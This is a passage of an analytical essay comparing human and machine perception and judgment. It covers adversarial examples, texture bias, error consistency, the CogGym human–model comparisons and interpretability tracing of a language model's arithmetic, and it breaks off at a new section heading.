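In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of a set of replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh (2019) suspected that some of the new network's success came from ordinary visible patterns, which the alterations might have strengthened very slightly. He trained a simple classifier on the relabelled pictures, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5 percent accuracy on the random-target set, so ordinary patterns probably explain part of the 63.3 percent. (Goh compares his figure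 with a total of 88 percent, but that is the ImageNet result.) On the fixed-target set, it scored 6.8 percent, which is below chance, so his test does not undermine the more surprising result.

Goh (2019) raised a second objection in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, that the definition lets a feature count as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a plainly visible pattern with a useless fragile one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. But an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled pictures would learn nothing that worked on ordinary ones.

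Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a different kind of adversarial example. At each step he changed a picture to push one network towards the wrong class and ten others towards the correct class. The ten differed from the first only in their random starts. The resulting pictures fooled the first network 98.6 percent of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8 percent of the time. Standard adversarial examples fooled a freshly trained network 52.1 percent of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his new examples, the network trained on them classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would have from the same training set.

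Some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns and others exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny this, only to argue that removing the quirks would leave the examples that exploit useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still distinguishes the two kinds, and calls the second "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. A forecaster can find the useful patterns by studying other networks trained on similar data, but a quirk of one network may not appear even in a copy trained with another random seed.

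Nakkiran's figures are also a reason for some caution about how much more networks rely on the hidden patterns than on visible content. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with standard adversarial examples, the new network gave the correct label 23.7 percent of the time and the label it had learned from the visible content 40.4 percent of the time. When he limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel value, the figures were 33.2 and 27.3 percent. Ilyas and colleagues found that the hidden patterns had the stronger effect in their own tests, so the result seems to depend on how the experimenter alters the pictures.

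He also inferred from their result, by symmetry, that an attacker could make a classifier give a systematically wrong label about 43.7 percent of the time. The attacker would alter every training picture imperceptibly and leave all the labels correct, so a person inspecting the training set would find nothing wrong.

### Real features or lens flares?

Buckner thinks these results reopen Goodman's riddle, because networks seem to generalise successfully from patterns as foreign to us as "grue". He asks whether the patterns are artefacts of the method or real features that only an "alien" perception can detect.

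In Buckner's sense, an artefact is neither signal nor noise. Noise would not have helped the new networks classify fresh photographs. A lens flare, for example, carries information because it shows where the light source is, even though nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner also gives an example from when he lived in Germany, where sunlight flickering through one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it was not part of the forest.

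A pattern that people cannot see may still be real rather than an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might not understand the birds' mating displays.

Buckner is right that successful prediction doesn't settle the matter, but he is too quick to treat "non-robust" as meaning "incomprehensible to humans". Ilyas and colleagues invite this reading by conflating the two in their abstract, although their formal definition requires only that a small change can reverse the feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a person could understand the pattern but rely on it less than a model does.

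One test Buckner proposes is triangulation, applying many dissimilar methods to the same data and trusting the patterns that keep turning up. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found turn up in several network designs. That is some evidence that they are real, but image networks are similar to one another, so the patterns could be artifacts of what the designs share. Buckner acknowledges this difficulty and says that researchers first need to learn which design choices produce which features.

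His other test is whether changing the feature would change the world. Treating the migraine would not alter the forest, so the aura fails the test. The test needs care with photographs, because editing a picture of a frog doesn't change the frog, whether the edit alters faint pixel patterns or paints out the eyes, which are real features of the animal. Applying the test properly would mean changing the animal and seeing whether the pattern changed with it.

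The distinction between "real" and "artefact" also seems less sharp than Buckner's question suggests. His visual system produced the aura in response to a flicker that a light meter could have measured. When predicting a network's outputs, it matters more whether a pattern still goes with the label when conditions change. A flare, for example, no longer gives the same information once somebody fits a different lens. The relabelling experiment tested new photographs, but they came from the same collections as the training set, so the patterns could reflect how people took or stored the photographs and not frogs themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) suggests that if non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It concludes that they do not meet this stricter standard.

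### When people see what the machine sees

Buckner describes two experiments that make the networks seem less alien. In one, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial images that look like nonsense and asked them to choose the label a computer would give each one. For most of the images, people chose the machine's label at rates well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture fairly well what things look like to people, but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person might agree that some wavy lines look more like a starfish than a bus, but would never call them a starfish.

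This counts against premise 3 as much as against premise 2. The participants adjusted for the machine, with some success, rather than assuming that it would judge as they did, since they themselves would have said that the picture showed nothing. But choosing from a list is much easier than naming the answer unaided, and the experiment used images with a visible pattern, whereas no one could find the gibbon in the altered panda by looking.

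Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that misled people as well as networks. People who saw one altered picture of a cat only briefly often took it for a dog. Some of the patterns that sway networks therefore seem to affect human vision too, at least at first glance. People recover when they have more time, so they and networks still judge such pictures differently in ordinary conditions. Part of this difference may arise because people can look again, which a standard classifier cannot do.

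### Shortcuts, texture and shape

Networks can also go wrong without an adversary, when they learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions where people expect the system to work. The fruit sorter's colour rule is one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note that researchers in comparative psychology and education know of related problems, and suggest that all learning systems, including biological ones, may take shortcuts. A pupil who memorises last year's answers, for example, is taking a shortcut. Machines may be unusual in which shortcuts they take.

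For several years, the standard example was image networks' reliance on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), also by Robert Geirhos and co-workers, studied convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small pattern detectors all over a picture. It introduced the cue-conflict test, which uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly chose the shape, and the networks mostly chose the texture. The test has 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, and a system's score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. For ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, 77% of those answers were texture answers.

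Recent work has found several problems with the test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) observe that the borrowed texture often covers the background as well as the object, and brings colours and bits of outline with it. They add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. When CNNs could choose from all their usual labels, they recognised only 4 percent of the shapes in the test pictures and 21 percent of the textures. People had trouble too, and their agreement about the textures was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is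 perfect.

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues by weakening one kind of information at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

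| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relies mainly on local shape, not on texture. Their own checks weaken this conclusion. By their measure, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Comparing observers within a column is safer. When texture was smoothed, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20 percent, compared with 2 percent for people.

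The last two rows are more relevant to present systems. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so better training alone closed much of the gap. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, came within about 3 percentage points of people in every column. This shows that CLIP tolerates the same kinds of damage as people, but not that it makes the same mistakes. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photographs with great confidence, so they were easy for networks to begin with.

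Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 pictures that present shape or texture in a pure form, from categories where one or the other is distinctive (an hourglass for shape, brain coral for texture). On this test, ResNet-50's texture preference drops to 0.49, which means no preference. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, both show a preference for shape. But the test measures how well a network recognises each cue by itself, so it is weaker evidence of which cue the network follows when the two conflict. ResNet-50's even balance also depends on how hard the chosen categories are.

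Image networks can still favour texture over shape when the two conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks mostly followed texture on a new set of conflicting pictures, while networks trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. The results since 2025 suggest that training on language brings a network's use of visual cues closer to a person's, and they do not support a fixed texture bias in image networks.

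Subject matter also makes a difference. ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those they trained on aerial and satellite photographs relied more on texture. The reliance on texture is reasonable, since a field or a housing estate looks much like a texture from above. A person who learned to sort such photographs might well come to rely on texture too.

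### Programs that copy themselves

The same kind of failure occurs outside vision. In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) used Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs copy themselves and evolve. Each program is a string of instructions, with 26 possible instructions at each position. An earlier search of all 5.43 trillion strings of length nine found exactly 36,171 that can replicate, so researchers know the right answer for every string of that length.

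Researchers trained a small network to distinguish strings that replicate from randomly chosen strings that don't. On held-out strings, half of each kind, it was right 99.97 percent of the time, with two false alarms and no misses. They then tried to fool it by changing a string one letter at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the network's confidence that the string was a replicator. Average confidence was about 80 percent after 50 tries and almost 100 percent after 150. None of the resulting strings could replicate, and most differed from the nearest replicator by three or four letters.

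People have no intuition about whether "yvwgwcwwb" copies itself, so they can't be misled by expecting the network to perceive the string as they do. The score of 99.97 percent would mislead them, because it is very weak evidence of how the network handles the strings that a search for high confidence will find.

Gupta and Adami tried six other types of classifier, including transformers and simple statistical methods, and the search fooled all of them, though one type was slightly harder to fool. They infer that all machine-learning methods share the weakness, but testing seven types on one problem cannot establish that. They also cite 2025 work by Gupta and co-workers in which an equally simple search, starting from a black canvas, fooled leading image classifiers with a few scattered coloured pixels. Image classifiers now make better use of shape, but evidently they can still be fooled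 by pictures that show nothing recognisable.

They worry about the search for life on other planets, where researchers have proposed classifiers that separate biological from non-biological samples on Earth with nearly 98 percent accuracy. They acknowledge that those classifiers use chemical measurements, not strings of instructions, so the experiment only suggests a possible weakness. A rock on Mars also would not have been selected for its ability to fool the classifier.

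But the Avida network would raise mostly false alarms even without such a search. It raised two false alarms among 3,618 non-replicators, a rate of about 0.055 percent. At that rate, testing all 5.43 trillion strings would produce about three billion false alarms, against 36,171 true replicators. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a rate ten times lower would produce about 300 million. This problem did not show up in the test set because half of its strings were replicators, compared with about one in 150 million of all possible strings.

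## How closely machine judgements and errors match human ones

A good test score also may not show how a machine's mistakes compare with a person's. Suppose a person and an image classifier each name 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. They might fail on the same ten, and then anyone who finds a photograph hard can expect the classifier to get it wrong too. But they might instead have no errors in common, so that the classifier fails only on photographs the person finds easy.

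### Counting shared mistakes

Error consistency measures how often two observers are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Observed agreement is the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their mistakes had nothing to do with one another. For two observers who are each 90 percent accurate, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 86 of the 100 photographs, then

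$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22.$$

In this case, the person and the classifier both misjudge three photographs, and each misjudges seven more that the other gets right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both misjudge only one photograph on average. When the person misjudges a photograph, the chance that the classifier does too is therefore 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for a photograph picked at random. κ would be 1 if all ten mistakes coincided and −0.11 if none did.

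The measure works badly on easy material. When both observers get 99 of 100 photographs right, κ depends entirely on whether they got the same one wrong. It also does not reflect which wrong answers they gave, so if both misjudge a blurred cat, this counts as agreement even when one answers "dog" and the other "kettle". A companion measure, misclassification agreement, covers only the items that both got wrong. It compares how often the two gave the same wrong label with how often they would have done so by chance.

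### Pictures that people find hard

Comparing human and machine mistakes requires pictures that people sometimes misidentify. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used an existing collection of pictures in 16 categories, with 14 kinds of alteration such as blur, noise and low contrast. The collection included answers that people had given in a laboratory. They tested 31 image models from three families: convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, vision-language models such as CLIP, and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another.

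A blur setting and a noise setting have no common unit, so Xu and colleagues put every distortion on one scale, according to how much harder it makes the pictures for people. They convert each accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean logit on distorted pictures} - \text{mean logit on undistorted pictures}}{\text{standard deviation on undistorted pictures}}.$$

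On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89 percent) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy to 50 percent has a logit of zero, so its score is −2.14/0.28, or about −7.6.

A statistical clustering method sorted the scores into four groups. The easiest group, "reference", contains pictures with little or no distortion. People make moderately more mistakes in the "near" group and many more in the "far" group. In the "extreme" group they do no better than chance (one in sixteen). The scale seems sensible, because people's patterns of error were more alike across pictures of the same difficulty than across pictures with the same kind of distortion.

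Xu and colleagues ranked the three families only in the near and far groups, because the reference pictures produce too few mistakes to compare and the extreme ones contain almost nothing that anyone can recognise. For each model, the researchers averaged the two measures of shared error and divided the result by the agreement between people on the same pictures.

| Difficulty for people | Which families' errors were most like people's |
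|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, both ahead of vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers, both ahead of convolutional networks |

(A sentence in the paper's introduction gives convolutional networks and vision transformers in the opposite order. The results, the abstract and the discussion all support the order in the table.)

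No model's overall score came close to the agreement between people. The gap was smaller for misclassification agreement, which measures whether the same wrong label is chosen, and several models came close to the human level on the near pictures. Some distortions therefore seem to lead people and models to the same wrong answer.

The ranking of model families is less certain than this gap. Each human figure for a distortion is based on four participants. The nine models that Xu and colleagues count as vision transformers include EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The vision-language models were also trained on different data from the rest, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

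### Does the resemblance fade in novel cases?

The convolutional networks mostly behave as premise 4 predicts, becoming less like people in novel cases. Their errors were fairly similar to people's on mildly distorted pictures, but error consistency fell almost to zero under strong blur or noise. So knowing that a person had failed on a heavily blurred picture barely helped predict whether the network had.

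For some distortions, however, error consistency was higher on mildly distorted pictures than on clear ones. Xu and colleagues say the reason is unclear. Perhaps people's few mistakes on clear pictures are often slips that no other observer would repeat, while mild distortion adds mistakes caused by the picture itself. Low contrast was another exception, because the convolutional networks remained competitive with the other families there, even in the far group.

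People also agree less with one another as pictures get worse, and someone who tries to predict a stranger's answer to a badly blurred picture will often be wrong. Some of the growing disagreement between a model and people therefore reflects disagreement among people, which is why Xu and colleagues divide by human agreement.

Their scale also measures how hard a picture is for people, not how novel it is for a machine. Someone who knows the fruit finds a green orange about as easy to recognise as a ripe one. A photograph of a green orange would therefore fall in the easiest group, where no ranking exists, even though the fruit sorter fails on this sort of picture. The experiment covers unusual pictures that people find hard, but premise 4 matters most for unusual pictures that people find easy.

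### Recent models describing scenes

Those 31 models include none of the large systems that now answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine systems from 2017 to 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Each system described each of 200 pictures in one sentence. Half the pictures were everyday scenes from a standard collection, and half were film stills of complicated social situations. Twenty people had described each picture, and fifty others voted for the best description, which served as the standard.

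The four oldest systems' descriptions of the film stills were worse than the human descriptions with the fewest votes, but those from the five newer systems came close to the human descriptions with the most. The newer systems did about as well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so they had not simply memorised the films. They seldom missed an important object, misnamed it or described something that wasn't there.

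Murlidaran and Eckstein found one remaining kind of difference when they covered a third of each picture at a time and compared the new descriptions with the old. The part that most affected a model's description was sometimes not the part that most affected people's. A model and a person can thus agree about a whole picture while relying on different regions of it, and then disagree when something hides one of those regions. This is a small-scale example of premise 4, but the evidence is thin. The cover had only three positions, so each comparison rests on a correlation between three pairs of numbers. The researchers also used language models from OpenAI and Google to score how similar two sentences were, although they had checked those scores against human raters.

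### Psychology experiments given to people and models

Everyday reasoning often involves questions without a right answer, such as how much a careless driver is to blame. CogGym, the project by Wu and colleagues that included the number-game trial, covers such judgements. It contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers, on subjects such as moral judgement, causes, other people's thoughts, the meaning of remarks and the behaviour of physical objects. The researchers put each experiment into a common file format, which software turns into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so both get closely matching instructions and questions. They tested fifty models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times on every question each model could handle.

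The main measure is $R^2$, the square of the correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer across the questions in an experiment. Suppose people give four drivers average blame ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80. A model that answers 20, 60, 40 and 80 matches people on the first and last drivers but swaps the middle two. The correlation is 0.8, so $R^2$ is 0.64. If a model instead rated every driver exactly 15 points higher than people did, $R^2$ would still be 1, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the correlation. For multiple-choice questions, the share of people who chose each option replaces the average rating.

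Even a model that imitated people perfectly would not reach an $R^2$ of 1, because the human averages contain some chance variation. To estimate a realistic ceiling, Wu and colleagues measured split-half reliability. They randomly divided the participants in an experiment into two halves, correlated the halves' averages, and repeated this 100 times. Half a group gives less stable averages than the whole group, so they used the standard Spearman–Brown correction, which replaces each correlation $r$ with $2r/(1+r)$. For example, a correlation of 0.93 between halves becomes 0.96, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.93 when squared.

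| $R^2$ with average human answers | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Best model, experiments with enough human data to estimate reliability | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| People (split-half, corrected) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best score in every case except the 0.60 for text, which xAI's Grok 4.3 achieved. Grok scored only 0.19 on images in the same set of experiments, so a model can fit well in one medium and poorly in another.

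Gemini's average of 0.43 for video may be unreliable. If it averaged 0.43 over all 85 video experiments but 0.23 over the 62 with enough human data, it must have averaged about 0.97 on the other 23, which is closer agreement than people reach with one another. Wu and colleagues also report that most of the video results lie between 0 and 0.3. Missing results for some experiments might explain the mismatch, but 0.23 seems safer to use.

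### How large the gap is

The human row in the table shows how well one group's averages predict another group's. One person's answers would predict them much less well. If thirty people take part in an experiment and each differs from the average only at random, a group-to-group $R^2$ of 0.93 implies an $R^2$ of only about 0.45 between one person's answers and a group's averages. By this rough calculation, the best models follow the average human answer to text questions more closely than a typical participant does.

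This makes the models look less strange, but the gap remains. Averaging over many people cancels out individual quirks, but averaging over a model's ten runs does not cancel its quirks in the same way, because the runs tend to repeat the same answer. The variation between runs was 72 percent as large as the variation between people for GPT-5.2, 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 percent for Claude Opus. Using several models does not help much either, since Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to match people badly on the same experiments.

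Models can estimate human disagreement better than they reproduce it. Wu and colleagues also asked each model how a group of people would divide over a question, and measured the distance between this estimate and the real division on a scale from 0 to 1. For text, Gemini's estimates had a median distance of 0.11. The spread of its own repeated answers had a median distance of 0.29, about the same as a guess that divides people evenly among all the options.

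Larger models matched people better. Among models whose size is public, the correlation between fit and the logarithm of size was between 0.7 and 0.85 for text, images and video. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, models with 2 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters scored 0.12, 0.35 and 0.49 on text. After Wu and colleagues allowed for size, newer open models fitted people's average answers significantly better than older ones only on video. OpenAI's models also improved unevenly. Between GPT-4o, from 2024, and the much later GPT-5.2, the score on images rose from 0.30 to 0.47, while the score on text went from 0.52 to 0.51. Over the same period, models came close to perfect scores on some standard tests of mathematics and programming.

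Training a model on human choices did not help here. Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, scored 0.42 on text, while the ordinary version, trained to follow instructions, scored 0.48. Centaur may have been worse at handling the instructions, since its developers started from a model without that training.

The subject of an experiment doesn't reliably predict how well a model will match people. Gemini did worst on physical reasoning, averaging 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. But within a single subject, it matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly better than chance in others, and results differed widely even between experiments from the same paper. So if a model usually judges blame as people do, that is only limited evidence that it will do so in a new kind of case.

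Faulty human data or mistakes in converting the experiments could also produce a poor fit. To check this, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments with new participants (521 participations in total). The new averages matched the original ones with a mean $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. So most of the gap seems real. It is smaller than the table suggests, presumably because new participants differ from the original ones more than two halves of the same group do. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did.

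The original papers might also have been in the models' training data. When Wu and colleagues removed the titles and authors' names, Gemini could still identify the paper behind 29 of 175 experiments, and Claude Opus 4.7 could identify five. Models did not match people significantly better on experiments whose papers they came closer to identifying, so memorization probably does not explain much of the match.

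### Three large disagreements

Wu and colleagues describe several trials in which people mostly agreed with each other but the best models answered differently. They chose these trials because the gap between people and models was large, as with the number game.

In one scenario, a friend asks Fred whether his new laptop was expensive, and Fred says, "It cost $51." Asked how likely various prices were, people gave the literal price of $51 a probability of only about 19 percent and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini gave $51 a probability of 100 percent in every run, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80 percent. The question has no established correct answer, and taking Fred at his word is reasonable, but the models' answers might surprise someone who relied on them to interpret an odd remark the way a friend would.

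In another trial, the task was to identify which of two uncovered objects matched an object under a cloth. Of 29 people, 97 percent correctly chose the bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table every time, and Claude Opus did so in nine of ten runs. Gemini's stated reason was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs. People seem to allow for the way a cloth hangs over an object, whereas the models treated the cloth's outline as the object's.

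In the last case, a map shows an island where pirates have landed. They walk straight to where they dig, passing close to a treasure map without picking it up. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rated their knowledge at 82 out of 100. Claude Opus gave an average rating of 28, and GPT-5.2 gave 36.

### Do models differ because they are better?

A model's answers could also differ from human ones because it makes fewer mistakes. Wu and colleagues reject this explanation for CogGym. In the 11 of 258 experiments that come from papers reporting how accurate people were, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 73 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gemini also matched people better in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them, with a correlation of 0.72, which is the opposite of what one would expect if superior reasoning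 had caused the differences.

The test covers only eleven experiments and one model. With so few experiments, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.19 to 0.93, and the failure to find a difference in accuracy is weak evidence that there is none.

The correlation between accuracy and fit to human judgements also comes partly from the choice of experiments. Wu and colleagues looked for experiments in which people perform close to the best possible level. When most people are right, a model that gives a different answer will usually be wrong, so poor accuracy and poor fit go together whatever causes them. The selection also leaves out tasks on which models now easily beat most people, such as competition mathematics. The eleven experiments make it unlikely that Gemini differs from people on ordinary reasoning mainly because it reasons better, but they can't show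 whether a model that outperformed people would resemble them less.

Some evidence from vision suggests that greater accuracy can go with errors that are less like people's, at least in some systems. On clear pictures, the models that Xu and colleagues tested were typically more accurate than people, and vision transformers were typically more accurate than convolutional networks. On mildly distorted pictures, the vision transformers' errors were the least like people's.

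For many of the other experiments, "better" has no clear meaning. If a model blames a driver more than people do, no measurement of the accident will show which judgement is right. In either case, someone who expects the model to judge as people do will predict its answer wrongly.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics often compare neural networks with an idealised picture of people. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which he first described in research on animals. In some comparisons of children with chimpanzees, the children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind a plastic screen. Sceptics who took human abilities for granted overlooked how much the comfortable setting might have helped the children.

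Buckner discusses the complaint that networks need far more data than people. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, whereas its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets about 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, because vision takes in roughly ten to twelve separate images a second. The brain also replays memories during sleep, so Buckner thinks it would be fairer to count tens of thousands of examples than one. Likewise, adults who learn a new handwritten character from one example have already spent years reading and writing other characters.

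He is right that one toy provides more than one example, but successive views of a toy are nearly copies of one another, so they can't be worth as much as the same number of different photographs. He cites networks that learn better from successive frames of video than from single pictures, however. The correction is also too small for Go, where Lee would have had to replay every game in his head about 2,000 times to match the program's total.

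The charge of unfairness has less force against Xu and colleagues and CogGym, because both measured people's answers to the same material and used people's agreement with one another as the standard. Some unfairness remains, since people have seen objects in fog and at dusk all their lives, while the convolutional networks had trained on a standard collection of photographs. The networks' accuracy may therefore have collapsed under heavy noise more because of what they had seen than because of how they learn. This would weaken the case for a deep difference in inductive bias, but a person who expects the networks to cope as people do would still find them just as hard to predict.

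Firestone, who also worked on the experiment with nonsense pictures, raises a different doubt in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, the behaviour that results from using it. A pianist with a sprained wrist plays badly but still knows the piece. Firestone argues that when a machine fails in a way people would not, the failure may reflect a deep difference in what it can do, or only a superficial obstacle. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. It discusses how to compare them fairly with people, leaving aside whether developers should make them more human-like.

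In the pirate example, GPT-5.2 explained its low rating by saying that the pirates had made a detour to get the map. The model seems to have misread the picture but then reasoned much as a person would, since a detour would be a good reason to think that the pirates did not know where to dig. In the runs where Gemini correctly noted that the pirates had walked past the map, it answered between 80 and 85, very close to the human average. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from misreading the picture rather than from reasoning about what others know. Wu and colleagues suggest that trouble with perception, or with the length of the input, may also explain some of the poor results on video.

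Buckner's reservation about this approach is that people can define a competence in different ways, so a dispute about what matters can look like a dispute about facts. He mentions critics who reserve "real" learning for those who can justify what they have learned with formal definitions and proofs. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. Someone could similarly insist that understanding the pirates includes reading the map correctly, and by that definition GPT-5.2 would lack the competence.

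A person who expects GPT-5.2 to answer about 82 and gets 36 has mispredicted it, whether the cause is superficial or deep. Knowing the cause helps to predict its answers when the circumstances change. If GPT-5.2 fails only at reading the picture, it should answer much as people do when it gets the same scene in words, but if it reasons differently about what the pirates know, its answers should still differ from theirs.

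## How language models arrive at their answers

Examining the steps between a question and an answer helps distinguish a misread picture from a different way of reasoning. Developers can record every number a language model calculates along the way, but the numbers are unlabeled. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers have made the most progress with arithmetic, where questions are short and everyone agrees on the answers.

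### Adding 36 and 59

Schools teach children to add 36 and 59 from right to left, carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, gets the same answer, 95, and found that it runs several calculations in parallel.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Some parts of the model respond when it has to add something near 57. They activate a part that represents adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a part that represents a sum near 92. Another path works out the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and retrieves the fact that such sums end in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

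As a simplification, suppose the model picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, it picks 95, which is 3 away, over 85, which is 7 away. Even a rough estimate gives the correct answer, as long as it is less than 5 away from the true sum.

Some of this resembles how people do arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. Plenty of people also do this sum in their heads by adding 60 and subtracting 1. But few would estimate the total and work out the last digit separately, then combine the two, as the model does.

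The part of the model that adds a 6 to a 9 is also active in text that contains no sums. In a list of scientific references, it was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one that adds a 9 to a 9, the model predicted 1998. This finding fits poorly with the contrast Ilievski and colleagues draw between abstraction in people and association in machines, because here a learned association between digits functions as a general rule.

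### How the tracing works

An artificial neuron in a language model usually has several unrelated functions, so a list of active neurons explains little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's internal processing with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number that ends in 9. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features had activated which others, removed the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand.

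The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppressed or swapped features in the original and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and looked up nine plus nine. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, but the same logic would have given 92. The two paths seem real, but the description of them is incomplete.

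The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. It also does not explain the model's attention patterns, which control what information moves from one word to another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose option B because something had marked it as correct, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

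Some of the other traces look much more like a person's steps. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin, although a more direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active. After the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated "rabbit" as a possible last word for the second line before starting that line. Published successes from one model can't show whether these familiar processes are more typical than unfamiliar ones.

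### Adding with angles

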